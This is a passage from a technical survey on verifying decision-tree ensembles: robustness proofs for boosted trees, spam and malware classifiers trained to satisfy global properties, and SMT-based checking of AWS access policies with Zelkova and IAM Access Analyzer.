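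Solving the relaxed problem, which allows fractional values, is faster but gives only a lower bound. For the altered ensemble, the bound is about 0.089, while the true value is 0.1. The relaxation works badly on large models. For Chen and colleagues' model of HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, it took 50 minutes per input, compared with 68 for the exact method, and its bound was an eighth of the exact value.

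In deeper trees, a test below the top may not lie on the input's path, so the equality between test and leaves becomes a pair of inequalities. One lets a leaf on the "yes" side be active only if the test is true, and the other lets a leaf on the "no" side be active only if it is false. When the ensemble uses several features, another variable represents the largest change to any of them, and the solver minimizes that variable. Users can also add constraints that keep the altered input meaningful. For example, if three columns encode whether a car is red, green or blue, a constraint can stop the solver from returning a car that is both red and green.

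Kantchelian and colleagues tested the method on images of the digits 2 and 6. Their boosted model had 1,000 trees and misclassified 0.25 per cent of the test images. They measured how far each of 100 images had to change before the prediction flipped, and did the same for a random forest and five models of other kinds. The two tree ensembles were the easiest to fool by all four measures of distance. They tested the neural network and one other model only with attacks, which give upper bounds on the distance, so those two may be less robust than they looked. But the solver gave exact results for the two linear models, as it did for the trees, and the linear models were still harder to fool.

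Kantchelian and colleagues then tried to harden the boosted trees. In each of 1,000 training rounds, they added an altered copy of every training image, with up to 28 pixels changed to mislead the model built so far. The hardened model made slightly fewer errors on ordinary images, but it was so hard to analyse that the solver hadn't finished after a day. They therefore gave the solver a flip from a fast attack as a starting point and took the best result after an hour. The hardened model appeared to be the most robust of all when measured by the number of changed pixels, but that figure is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove an improvement. The hardened model was less robust than the original by the other three measures, and this result holds because the solver found actual flips at those shorter distances.

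### Boxes that overlap

Finding $r^*$ for a tree ensemble is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. It is easy for a single tree because each leaf is a box, and $r^*$ is the distance to the nearest box with a different label. Chen and colleagues extend this approach to ensembles. An input lies in one box from each tree, so a combination of leaves can occur only if their boxes have a point in common.

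If every two boxes in a set overlap, they all share a point. In one dimension, each box is an interval. If every pair overlaps, the interval that starts furthest to the right starts before any other ends, so all of them contain the points just after that start. With more features, the same argument applies to each feature separately. Circles lack this property, since three circles can overlap pairwise and still have no point in common.

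This means checking pairs is enough. Chen and colleagues draw a graph with a node for every leaf that an input within distance $\varepsilon$ could reach, and connect two nodes if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of nodes that are all connected to one another. The cliques with one leaf per tree correspond exactly to the sets of outputs that the trees can produce together. Proving a negative prediction robust means showing that no such clique has a positive total.

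Suppose the two-tree ensemble above receives the input 0.4, and the allowed change is 0.2. The altered input can lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, so all four leaves are reachable. The quickest bound adds up the best leaf of each tree: 1 + 1.5 = +2.5. Because this is positive, it proves nothing. Checking which leaves fit together gives a better answer:

| Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Where the boxes overlap | Score |
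|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +1.5 | 0.2 to 0.3 | −0.5 |
| −2 | −2 | 0.3 to 0.5 | −4 |
| +1 | −2 | 0.5 to 0.6 | −1 |
| +1 | +1.5 | nowhere | (impossible) |

The highest score any allowed input can produce is −0.5, so the prediction is safe. The graph rules out the same impossible pair of leaves as the constraint $p_1 \le p_2$ did in the MILP.

### Merging trees in groups

Listing every clique takes too long for hundreds of trees unless there are very few features. Chen and colleagues therefore merge the trees in groups and stop when the bound is good enough. Two more trees show how this works, with the input still 0.4 and the allowed change still 0.2. Tree 3 returns −0.5 for inputs up to 0.5 and +0.8 above that. Tree 4 returns +0.4 for inputs up to 0.3 and −0.1 above that.

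Adding the highest leaf value from each of the four trees gives an upper bound of +3.7. We can tighten this bound by merging trees 1 and 2 into one group and trees 3 and 4 into another, keeping only the pairs of leaves that overlap. Trees 1 and 2 can then reach at most −0.5 together, and trees 3 and 4 at most +0.7. Their sum, +0.2, is much lower but still positive, so it doesn't prove that the prediction is safe. No input can reach both maximums, because the first requires an input of at most 0.3 and the second requires one above 0.5. Merging the two groups removes this combination and leaves a highest score of −0.3, for inputs just above 0.5. Because this score is negative, the prediction cannot flip.

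The overlap of each pair is also a box, so each merged group can be treated as a tree with more leaves and merged again. The bound is exact once all the trees are in one group. Before that it may be too high but never too low, so the user can stop at any level and keep a valid result. If the upper bound on the score is not positive within some distance, no flip exists within that distance, which is therefore a lower bound on $r^*$. If the bound is positive but not yet exact, a flip may or may not exist.

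The method usually needs few levels of merging. Chen and colleagues merged the 300 trees of a robustly trained HIGGS model once, in groups of four, and the proved distance was already 75 per cent of the exact one. A refinement that also accounts for overlaps between neighbouring groups raised the proved distance for the ordinary HIGGS model from 79 to 82 per cent of the exact one, but increased the time per input from 1.29 to 22.1 seconds.

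### What the 2019 results showed

The following figures are averages for ordinary boosted trees, without any special training for robustness. "Proved distance" is the lower bound from merging.

| Data | Trees | Distance found by attack | Exact $r^*$ (MILP) | Proved distance | Proved / exact | MILP time | Merging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 300 | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 79% | 68 min | 1.29 s |
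| Web spam | 100 | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 66% | 47.2 s | 0.40 s |
| Ten digits | 200 | 0.070 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 100% | 367 s | 5.14 s |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 1,000 | 0.152 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 81% | 23.0 s | 0.59 s |

Chen and colleagues ran the MILP on only 50 inputs for HIGGS and the ten digits because it was so slow, compared with 500 for the other methods. The percentages in those two rows are therefore approximate, because they compare averages over different samples.

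The spam row has the loosest bound, but a tighter one would hardly have changed the conclusion. Whether the average page is safe against shifts of up to 0.0005 or 0.00076, a spammer who can shift every feature by a thousandth of its range can usually get past the filter. For ordinary models, the verifier was mainly useful for showing that they were more fragile than the attack had made them appear.

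Training for robustness chooses each split by how well it performs when an adversary moves the data points in the worst way. This raised the average $r^*$ from 0.00076 to 0.015 for web spam, and from 0.011 to 0.264 for the ten digits. The digit model was 98.0 per cent accurate with either training method, but accuracy on HIGGS fell from 76.0 to 70.9 per cent.

The robust digit model, with 200 trees, gave the most encouraging result. Chen and colleagues proved that 78 per cent of its test predictions were correct and would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 0.2, a fifth of the range from black to white. Each image took 12.6 seconds, compared with about 10 minutes using MILP. The model classified another 20 per cent of the test images correctly, but the method could not prove that those predictions would hold. Some of them may really flip within that range, and for others the bound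 may have been too loose, so the true share of robust predictions is at least 78 per cent.

The same method works for boxes of any shape. Chen and colleagues let one pixel take any value from 0 to 1 while holding the others fixed, to map the pixels that cannot change a given prediction by themselves. Unlike an ordinary importance score, this map is guaranteed to be correct. However, it covers only changes to a single pixel, so changing two of these pixels together could still flip the prediction.

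### Newer tools

Merging takes only a handful of steps, but each is exponentially harder than the last, so it often stalls after the first few. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presents Veritas, a tool meant to avoid this by building cliques one leaf at a time and always extending the most promising one. Veritas rates a partial clique by adding the values of the leaves chosen so far to the value of the best compatible leaf in each remaining tree.

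In the two-tree example, if Veritas starts with tree 1's leaf of −2, the best compatible leaf of tree 2 is +1.5, for a total of −0.5. If it starts with the leaf of +1, the only compatible leaf is −2, for a total of −1. The higher total, −0.5, is an upper bound on the score, so a single step proves the prediction safe. Veritas can also give less weight to the estimate for the remaining trees. It then completes cliques sooner and can return concrete inputs, which merging can do only if it runs to the end.

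Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with merging on digit models with 50 trees. Veritas reached merging's best bound faster than merging did in 98 per cent of 12,600 calculations, and more than 1,000 times faster in 59 per cent. Its better bounds changed the final distance in only 15.5 per cent of cases. Perhaps more usefully, in 99 per cent of cases Veritas also found an input that flipped the prediction just beyond the distance it had proved safe, showing that the distance was exact.

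Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, ran Veritas and the 2016 MILP encoding on 10,000 inputs for each of ten datasets. For boosted trees on HIGGS, MILP took 3.7 hours in total and Veritas 1.4 minutes. For web spam the times were 23.7 minutes and 25.8 seconds. The MILP time for HIGGS averages 1.3 seconds per input, but it isn't comparable with the 68 minutes of 2019, because Cascioli and colleagues trained different models on a smaller version of the data and stopped each search after a minute. They also allowed Veritas changes of up to 0.08 on HIGGS, nearly 30 times the average $r^*$ of the 2019 model. At that distance most inputs probably have a flip, and finding one flip is usually quicker than proving that none exists. Random forests were harder. On six of the ten datasets, MILP hit a six-hour limit before it finished.

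Their own method speeds up finding flips more than proving that none exist. Flips in a given ensemble tend to use the same few features, so the method freezes all the others and removes the branches that become unreachable. Searching the smaller trees was up to 36 times faster. But when this search finds no flip, one that uses a frozen feature may still exist, which happened in 6.4 per cent of cases on average. A proof therefore still needs the full ensemble, and when they went back to it after each failed search, the speedup was at most about sevenfold.

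Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) report less favourable results in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*. They gave a verifier called SILVA 10 seconds for each input of ordinary boosted models. On web spam, with changes of up to 0.0008, it timed out so often that the share of robust predictions could have been anywhere from 61 to 98 per cent. On a smaller spam model, SILVA took 216 seconds for 500 inputs with changes of up to 0.0004 and 2,142 seconds with changes of up to 0.0008, presumably because larger changes can reach more leaves. They did not test Veritas, and they were arguing for ensembles trained to be easy to verify, so their results may understate what other tools could do with ordinary models.

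The 2016 encoding is still used. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* ran it with an open-source solver and found that methods that quickly trained accurate, robust models tended to produce models that were slow to verify. Kumar lists a newer framework that combines MILP with SMT to analyse the sensitivity of ensembles with up to 800 trees. Local checks on hundreds of trees are therefore often practical, but how long they take depends heavily on the data, the training method and the distance.

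### What a local guarantee covers

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* observes that researchers had generally picked that distance arbitrarily for each dataset, and proposes using the distance at which an ordinary random forest loses a tenth of its correct predictions. This makes results easier to compare across datasets, but it reflects how fragile a certain model is, not which changes are harmless in practice. For the earthquake data, a distance of 0.05 would treat 28 centimetres of groundwater depth and half a percentage point of slope as equally small changes, and an engineer would have to decide whether that makes sense.

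A robust prediction can still be wrong. A model that answered "no spreading" everywhere would be perfectly robust. Proving that a prediction is robust when it breaks Kumar's groundwater rule would only show that the model's predictions for many similar sites break the rule too. Verified accuracy avoids part of this problem by counting only correct predictions, but that requires already knowing the right answer.

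Someone who has never opened the 200-tree digit model, and knows only that 78 per cent of its test predictions are verified at 0.2, knows that each of those predictions is right and that no change of up to 0.2 per pixel will alter it. No number of tests could establish this, because it covers infinitely many altered images. But a new handwritten 6 will almost certainly differ from every test image by more than 0.2 in at least one pixel, and then none of the existing proofs applies to it. Each proof covers a box with sides of at most 0.4 in a space of 784 dimensions, or at most about one part in 10³¹² of all possible images. That fraction exaggerates the problem, since most of the remaining space is visual noise that nobody will ever submit.

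If new images come from the same source as the test set, the person can expect the model to be right and provably stable on about 78 per cent of them. This is a statistical estimate, and it may fail if new images differ from those in the test set. The person could also run the verifier on each new image, which would show whether the prediction is stable but not whether it is correct. The local proofs guarantee nothing about inputs that nobody has checked. A guarantee for those inputs requires a global property, such as those that researchers have imposed on security classifiers.

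## Security rule sets trained until no counterexample remains

An attacker has no reason to stay near inputs that someone has verified, and a spammer can open an account that resembles nothing in the test set. A limit on how much an attacker may change an input is also a poor fit for malware. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) contrasts malware with a forged bank logo in a spam email, which the forger can alter only slightly before the recipient notices. Nobody looks at the bytes of a program, so an attacker can pad malware with any amount of useless code, provided it still runs.

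Inputs drift over time even when nobody is attacking. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) studied Android apps that appeared on Google Play from 2021 to 2024. Its detectors use text strings extracted from each app, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. Eighty-five per cent of the distinct strings in the test period had never occurred in the training year.

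Researchers still develop local guarantees for malware detectors. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) describes a detector that adds random noise to a program's features many times, classifies each noisy copy with boosted trees and takes a vote. If the vote is clear enough, a statistical bound gives a distance within which the result should stay the same. But the guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, and padding a program may change its features by much more than that distance.

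In 2021 Yizheng Chen and colleagues (not the Chen group that verified boosted trees in 2019) trained classifiers to satisfy properties for every possible input. The classifiers detect spam accounts on Twitter, spam web addresses, and cryptojacking sites, which secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency.

### Clauses that add up

Their model is a logic ensemble, a rule set in which each clause joins one or more tests with "and", and adds a fixed value to the score when all its tests are true:

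$$F(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_k r_k\, C_k(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $C_k(\mathbf{x})$ is 1 if clause $k$ is true of the input and 0 otherwise, and $r_k$ is the clause's value. A score of 0 or more means "malicious". The usual conversion, $g(F) = 1/(1+e^{-F})$, turns the score into a probability.

Any tree ensemble can be written in this form, with one clause per leaf. Each clause consists of the tests on the path to its leaf and has the leaf's value. The toy ensemble from the first section becomes four clauses: x ≤ 0 adds 1, x > 0 adds 2, y ≤ 3 adds 0, and y > 3 adds −3. At x = 1, y = 4, the second and fourth are true and the score is −1, as before. Kumar's earthquake model would become 2,380 clauses, which are no easier to read than the trees, but the form is useful for training. For any fixed input, the tests determine which clauses are true, and the score is the sum of the $r_k$ of the true clauses.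 A requirement on the score is therefore a linear constraint on the clause values.

### Five properties for every input

Yizheng Chen and colleagues defined five global properties. In the formulas below, $\mathbf{x} \sim_J \mathbf{x}'$ means that $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}'$ agree on every feature outside the set $J$, and each formula must hold for all pairs of inputs.

| Property | Formula | Evasion it rules out |
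|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | $\mathbf{x} \sim_{\{j\}} \mathbf{x}'$ and $x_j \le x'_j \Rightarrow F(\mathbf{x}) \le F(\mathbf{x}')$ | Looking harmless by doing more of something suspicious |
| Stability | $\mathbf{x} \sim_{\{j\}} \mathbf{x}' \Rightarrow \lvert F(\mathbf{x}) - F(\mathbf{x}')\rvert \le c$ | Swinging the score by pushing one cheap feature to an extreme |
| High confidence | $\mathbf{x} \sim_{\{j\}} \mathbf{x}'$ and $g(F(\mathbf{x})) \ge \delta \Rightarrow F(\mathbf{x}') \ge 0$ | Escaping a confident detection by changing one cheap feature |
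| Redundancy (two groups) | $\mathbf{x} \sim_J \mathbf{x}'$ and $g(F(\mathbf{x})) \ge \delta \Rightarrow F(\mathbf{x}') \ge 0$, for $J = J_1$ and for $J = J_2$ | Escaping a confident detection by changing one whole group of cheap features |
| Small neighbourhood | $d(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}') \le \varepsilon \Rightarrow \lvert F(\mathbf{x}) - F(\mathbf{x}')\rvert \le c\,\varepsilon$ | Moving the score a long way by nudging many features slightly |

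The distance $d$ in the last row is the largest change to any feature, measured in standard deviations of that feature. Someone has to choose $\varepsilon$ in advance, because no useful rule set could satisfy the formula for every $\varepsilon$. A rule set's score moves in jumps, and these would stay the same size as the limit on score changes shrank to zero with $\varepsilon$.

Stability can imply the high-confidence property. If $\delta$ is 98 per cent, a confident detection has a score of at least ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.89. A classifier whose score never changes by more than 3.89 when feature $j$ changes therefore has the high-confidence property for $j$. The converse fails because the high-confidence property doesn't constrain inputs that score below 3.89.

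Unlike ordinary robustness, all five properties can hold globally. They let the prediction flip near the decision boundary and limit how far or in which direction the score can move, or they protect only confident detections. However, a classifier that scores every input 0 satisfies all five, and one whose score never reaches 98 per cent satisfies the high-confidence and redundancy properties without protecting anything. A proof of these properties is therefore of little use unless one also knows how much spam the classifier catches, and how much of it with confidence.

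### Searching for a pair that breaks a property

Each property compares two inputs, so the verifier puts two copies of the classifier into one integer program, as in Kumar's check of rule B. Each copy has a binary variable for every test and every clause. For a clause with tests $p$ and $q$, the constraints $z \le p$, $z \le q$ and $z \ge p + q - 1$ make its variable $z$ equal 1 exactly when both tests are true. The two copies share their variables for every feature that must stay the same. To check stability, the solver maximizes the difference between the two scores. If the maximum is at most $c$, the property holds everywhere; otherwise the solver has found a pair of inputs that breaks it.

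The small-neighbourhood property needs extra variables because both inputs can vary in every feature. For each test $x_j < \eta$, one variable records whether $x_j$ is below $\eta - \sigma_j\varepsilon$ and another whether it is below $\eta + \sigma_j\varepsilon$, where $\sigma_j$ is the feature's standard deviation. If $x_j$ lies between the two limits, the first variable is 0, the second is 1, and a small change can flip the test. The published paper gave the difference between the two variables in this case as 0. The accompanying *Errata* correct this to 1 and explain that the code was already right, so the results stand.

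Requiring a difference of 0 would exclude every input close to a threshold, and only for those inputs can a small change matter. So a verifier that followed the printed description could have declared any classifier safe.

These searches can take a very long time in the worst case. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (2025) proves that a closely related problem is NP-hard. The problem is to decide whether changing only certain features can alter the decision, taking the ensemble's confidence into account. It remains hard even if each tree has a single test, because choosing the answers to the tests can amount to choosing numbers that add up to a target.

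In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) measure how widespread a fault is, which a single pair of inputs cannot show. Their tool, XCount, estimates how many of the boxes formed by an ensemble's thresholds have a partner that differs only in the chosen features but gets a very different score. It gives a margin of error for the estimate and the probability that the estimate is within it. They ran XCount on 3,194 problems, with ensembles of 10 to 100 trees and depths of 3 to 6, and report that it was about ten times faster than general-purpose counting tools. Such a count could show whether a classifier that still fails a property is close to satisfying it or far from it. However, the count gives every box equal weight, including those that no real account will ever fall into.

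### Repairing the clause values

Yizheng Chen and colleagues train the classifier by alternating two procedures. The "booster" adds clauses to make the classifier more capable, much as ordinary boosting adds trees. The "fixer" then enforces the properties with a loop that engineers also use to build controllers. In each round, the verifier searches for a counterexample, and the fixer turns it into a constraint on the clause values and retrains the classifier under all the constraints collected so far.

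They illustrate a counterexample with two websites that differ only in having one or three web workers. A web worker is a script that the browser runs in the background, and a mining site may start several to use more of the visitor's processor. Suppose a small, hypothetical classifier has these clauses:

| Clause | Value |
|---|---|
| Keeps a connection open, fewer than 2 workers | $r_1 = 0.6$ |
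| Keeps a connection open, 2 or more workers | $r_2 = 0.2$ |
| Keeps no connection open | $r_3 = -0.5$ |
| Contains hashing code, fewer than 3 workers | $r_4 = 0.3$ |
| Contains hashing code, 3 or more workers | $r_5 = -0.4$ |
| Contains no hashing code | $r_6 = -0.3$ |

Take a site with an open connection and hashing code. With one worker it scores 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and the classifier flags it. With three workers it scores 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, and it gets through. The operator can escape detection by starting two more workers, which also lets the site mine faster. If the designer requires the score never to fall as workers increase, this pair is a counterexample, and it gives the constraint

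$$r_1 + r_4 \le r_2 + r_5$$

Real retraining would look for the values that best fit the training data under this constraint, but to keep the arithmetic simple, suppose it spreads the correction of 1.1 evenly over the four values. They become 0.325, 0.025, 0.475 and −0.125, and both sites now score 0.35. But a site with two workers scores 0.475 + 0.025 = 0.5, so going from two workers to three still lowers the score. The verifier returns that pair, and cancelling the shared $r_2$ gives a second constraint, $r_4 \le r_5$. Spreading this correction evenly sets both values to −0.05.

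| Workers | Score at the start | After the first repair | After the second repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.425 |
| 3 or more | −0.2 | 0.35 | 0.425 |

On the third request, the verifier finds no counterexample for any site, so the property holds. The repair has also weakened hashing code as evidence. It used to add up to 0.6 to a site's score, and now it adds only 0.25.

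Adding the two websites to the training data, the way Kantchelian and colleagues hardened their digit model, would make the classifier more likely to get them right. A constraint guarantees that it does, and also covers every other pair of sites that makes the same clauses true. High confidence is harder to enforce because a counterexample can be repaired either by making the classifier less sure about the first input or by making it flag the second. A stricter, linear requirement removes this choice by letting the score fall by at most 3.89 from the first input to the second.

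If the tests stay fixed, the fixer must eventually finish, because the thresholds produce finitely many pairs of boxes to constrain and each round adds a constraint that the current values break. A solution always exists, since setting every clause value to 0 satisfies all five properties. However, the resulting classifier may not be useful, and the process may take too long. The number of possible pairs can be enormous, each round includes another hard search, and the last round is often the slowest because it has to prove that no counterexample remains.

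### What the guarantees cost

Yizheng Chen and colleagues trained a spam-account classifier that satisfies all five properties. Its true positive rate (the share of spam accounts it catches) was 5.4 per cent lower than that of ordinary boosted trees, and its false positive rate (the share of genuine accounts it wrongly flags) was 0.1 per cent higher. If these are percentage points, it misses 54 more of every 1,000 spam accounts and wrongly flags one more of every 1,000 genuine ones.

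That guarantee reduces detection performance less than monotonicity alone does in some Android malware detectors. Herzog and colleagues trained each detector on apps from 2021 and updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps. They then simulated attackers who copy up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps into each malicious one. The table gives results for three of the detectors. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

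| Detector | F1 without attacks | Detected malware that the strongest attack hides | F1 when attackers modify all malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees | 38.1 | 100% | 9.1 |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9 | 0% | 23.9 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 38.4 |

In the last column, the monthly updates include the modified apps, so the ordinary trees have been trained on examples of the attacks. The zeros are guaranteed without an experiment, because the attackers can only add features and adding features never lowers those models' scores.

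Monotone trees lose 37 per cent of their F1 because no feature can lower an app's score. If a harmless app contains every feature of a malicious one and a few more, a monotone detector must give the harmless app at least as high a score. The spam-account classifier must be monotone only in chosen features, which may be one reason it loses less, although the data and measures differ too much for a direct comparison. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how many attackers try to evade detection, because ordinary trees do much better than monotone ones if none do and much worse if all do.

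MalSets, Herzog and colleagues' design, recovers most of the loss in a different way. A neural network turns each feature into 200 numbers, the detector keeps the largest value in each of the 200 positions, and a final step adds these up with weights that are never negative. Adding a feature can never lower a maximum, so it can never lower the score. This short argument needs no solver and holds for a network that nobody can read. The argument works for this one property because the designers built the model around it, whereas the fixer can enforce several properties on the same set of clauses.

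### Deciding which features are cheap

The properties for the spam-account classifier depend on judgements about which features an attacker can easily change. A spammer can rewrite a profile description in seconds but can't make a new account three years old. A designer might therefore apply stability, high confidence and redundancy to the description but not to account age.

Suppose a classifier has twelve clauses for account age, each of which subtracts 0.5 from the spam score for another three months. A new account that posts obvious spam scores 4.2, which is a 98.5 per cent probability of spam. The verifier proves all five properties, including that no cheap change gets the account past the classifier, that the score never rises with age, and that each step is within the small-neighbourhood limit. Then someone starts selling old accounts for a few cents. The spammer buys a three-year-old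 account and posts the same spam. Its score is 4.2 − 6 = −1.8, or 14 per cent, so the account gets through even though every proof is still valid.

Someone reading the twelve clauses would see how heavily the classifier relies on age, and might ask what an old account costs. The list of proved properties wouldn't prompt that question. A solver could give a similar warning if someone used it to compute how far each feature, not only the cheap ones, can move the score by itself. Age could move it by 6, more than enough to overturn a confident detection.

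Some features have to be treated as hard for an attacker to change. If an attacker could change all of them together, redundancy would require the classifier to flag every possible input once it confidently flagged one. The classifier must rely partly on features that attackers can't easily fake, and people have to decide which those are.

Designers can also misjudge which way attackers can move a feature. Gimenez and colleagues prove that a detector is safe if attackers can only increase its features and its score never falls when they do. They then describe an attacker who replaces calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to an equivalent, CreateFileEx. If each CreateFile call adds 2 to the score and each CreateFileEx call adds 0.5, every replacement lowers the score by 1.5. The score still never falls when either count rises, but the proof doesn't apply because the attacker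 can lower the CreateFile count. Proportions are even easier to misjudge, because an attacker who adds text to a program without removing anything lowers the share of every character that the new text doesn't contain.

Herzog and colleagues restrict their guarantee to additions for this reason and leave the removal of incriminating features as an open problem. Replacing the two counts with their total fixes the problem of swapped functions, because the swap leaves the total unchanged, but someone has to know about the swap first. Gimenez and colleagues also built a detector, ERDALT, that learns such combinations from examples of past attacks. They describe it as only empirically robust, because its protection depends on the attacks in its training data.

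## Cloud access policies checked by solver

The largest everyday use of solvers in place of reading is checking rules that people write themselves. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out storage and computing power over the internet, and its customers write policies controlling who may do what with their data. A policy is a list of statements, each allowing or denying certain actions on certain resources to certain people or programs. A request succeeds if at least one statement allows it and no statement denies it. The statements have no scores to add up, unlike the clauses of a learned spam classifier.

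Many of these policies are short enough to read. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues (2020), in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, sampled 1,387 policies in use and kept the 165 most complicated. Half of these had 91 lines or fewer, and the longest had 810. The policies are difficult to check because their statements interact. An allow statement has no effect wherever a deny statement overlaps it, so the statements can't be checked only one at a time, as was also true of the explainable boosting machine's curves.

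### An allow statement and a deny statement

AWS built a tool called Zelkova that translates policies into formulas and passes them to SMT solvers. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, illustrate it with a university course that keeps its files in a storage container, or bucket, called cs240. The bucket's policy has two statements:

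1. Allow everyone to read every file in cs240.
2. Deny students permission to read the file Answer.pdf in cs240.

Someone might write this to keep the exam answers from students. Zelkova describes a request with three variables: the principal $p$ (who is asking), the action $a$ and the resource $r$. The two statements become

$$\begin{aligned}
Y_0:\quad & a = \text{getObject} \,\wedge\, r \text{ matches cs240/*} \\
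Y_1:\quad & a = \text{getObject} \,\wedge\, p = \text{students} \,\wedge\, r = \text{cs240/Answer.pdf}
\end{aligned}$$

getObject is the action of reading a file, and the asterisk stands for any text. $Y_0$ doesn't contain $p$ because the first statement applies to everyone. The policy allows a request exactly when $Y_0 \wedge \neg Y_1$ is true.

To check whether strangers can read the bucket, we add the constraint that $p$ is neither "students" nor "tas" (the teaching assistants). The solver can return $p$ = visitor, $a$ = getObject, $r$ = cs240/Answer.pdf. The first statement allows this request, and the second doesn't apply because the visitor isn't in the group "students". Anyone on the internet can therefore read the answers, including a student who uses a different account. An attentive reader would probably notice this in a policy of two statements, but might miss it in one of 91 lines.

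### Another policy as the specification

The intended policy presumably lets students read the exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Call this policy $X$ and the faulty one $Y$. To check whether $X$ is at most as permissive as $Y$, Zelkova uses the solver to search for a request that satisfies $X \wedge \neg Y$, meaning that $X$ allows it and $Y$ refuses it. No such request exists, so $X$ is at most as permissive as $Y$. But the visitor's request satisfies $Y \wedge \neg X$, so $Y$ is strictly more permissive. In 2018 Zelkova reported only the verdict (less permissive, more permissive, equivalent or incomparable), and Backes and colleagues listed returning the request itself as future work.

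This comparison lets customers write a specification in the policy language they already use. Suppose the university wants to allow reading only from its own private network. An administrator writes a second policy that allows reading from that network and all other actions from anywhere. Any policy no more permissive than this one satisfies the requirement. A policy can also serve as a lower bound. Amazon GuardDuty, a threat-detection service, needs certain permissions to work, and Zelkova checks that a new customer's policy grants at least those.

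The administrator can still get the bound wrong. If the list of other actions leaves out deleting files, Zelkova will reject harmless policies that allow deletion, and someone will soon notice. But if the administrator replaces the list with an asterisk to save typing, the bound also allows reading from anywhere. Every policy then passes, so Zelkova produces no counterexample that would reveal the mistake.

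### Ready-made questions

Most customers don't have to write a bound, because Zelkova has built-in checks, mainly for whether a resource is open to the world. The AWS storage console uses one of these checks to label each bucket "Public" or "Not Public". AWS also scans its own accounts and automatically reports each violation to the owner of the resource. On its security blog, AWS promises customers that "you no longer need to think about what questions to ask".

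The built-in checks can catch faults that are very hard to see. Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a message queue. Both let anyone send a message if its source is "mytopic", but the second adds the prefix ForAllValues to the condition. The conditions translate to:

| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| Without the prefix | the request has a source $\wedge$ source = mytopic |
| With ForAllValues | the request has a source $\Rightarrow$ source = mytopic |

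A request with no source fails the first condition but passes the second, so the second policy lets anyone write to the queue. Zelkova correctly marks only the second policy as open to the world. A person who doesn't know that a missing source satisfies a "for all values" condition would probably guess that the phrase makes the condition stricter.

A solver needs an exact definition of "public". *Block Public Access* (2020) defines a policy as safe if it allows access only to trusted principals. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that AWS trusts the accounts, networks and users named in the policy itself, so the customer doesn't have to list them separately. A policy that allows access to anyone else is public. This definition works less well for internet addresses, because a policy may name a whole range of them, so Zelkova also classifies a policy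 as public if it allows access from more than a set number of addresses. The same paper reports that detecting public policies took less than 3 seconds for 99.999 per cent of those evaluated.

The definition takes its trusted entities from the policy being checked, so if a customer mistypes an account number, the check treats whoever owns that account as trusted. The check also doesn't test whether the policy does what the customer intended. Suppose the lecturer repairs the cs240 policy by letting only students and teaching assistants read the bucket, and deletes the deny statement, thinking it is no longer needed. The check passes because the bucket is no longer public, but every student can read the answers. Comparing the policy with $X$ would reveal the fault, but only if someone had written $X$.

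Some organizations have requirements that no general check could anticipate. Stedi, a software company, must prove that its own staff and accounts can never access customers' data. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes how the company built its own translation of AWS policies for the solver Z3 to prove this.

### Summaries of who has access

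Writing a good question for the solver takes skill. Backes and colleagues (2020) point out that users must work out which criteria matter to them, express these formally and interpret the result. They propose asking "who has access?" instead of "is this policy correct?" and letting the customer judge the answer. AWS offers this approach as a service called IAM Access Analyzer.

Their example is a policy with three statements. The first allows requests from network A or network B. The second allows requests from organization 2. The third denies requests from network B unless they come from organization 1. The combined effect is:

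| Does the request succeed? | Organization 1 | Organization 2 | Any other organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | yes | yes | yes |
| Network B | yes | no | no |
| Any other network | no | yes | no |

The analyzer returns three findings: access is open to network A, to organization 2, and to organization 1 when it uses network B. Listing the five successful combinations would also be accurate, but real policies have many more fields, and the list would soon become too long.

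To get these, the analyzer starts with the broadest possible finding, "anyone", and uses Zelkova to check whether it covers a successful request that no narrower finding would cover. There is no such request, because every successful request involves network A, network B, organization 1 or organization 2, so the analyzer tries those four next. It keeps "network A", which covers requests from organizations not named in the policy, and keeps "organization 2" for a similar reason. "Network B" is too broad, because every successful request from network B also comes from organization 1. "Organization 1" is also too broad, because all its successful requests come from network A or B. The only narrower finding left to try is the combination of network B and organization 1, which the analyzer keeps after its sixth and last query.

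The finding "organization 2" slightly overstates the access, because the policy denies that organization's requests from network B. Findings can overstate access, but together they never omit any, so a customer who accepts every finding has accepted everything the policy allows. The customer still has to read the findings, but they are shorter than the policy, and the solver has shown that they cover all of it. *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, the abstract of a talk about the service, describes this as reversing the usual order of work, since the tool finds properties first and customers then say which ones they intended.

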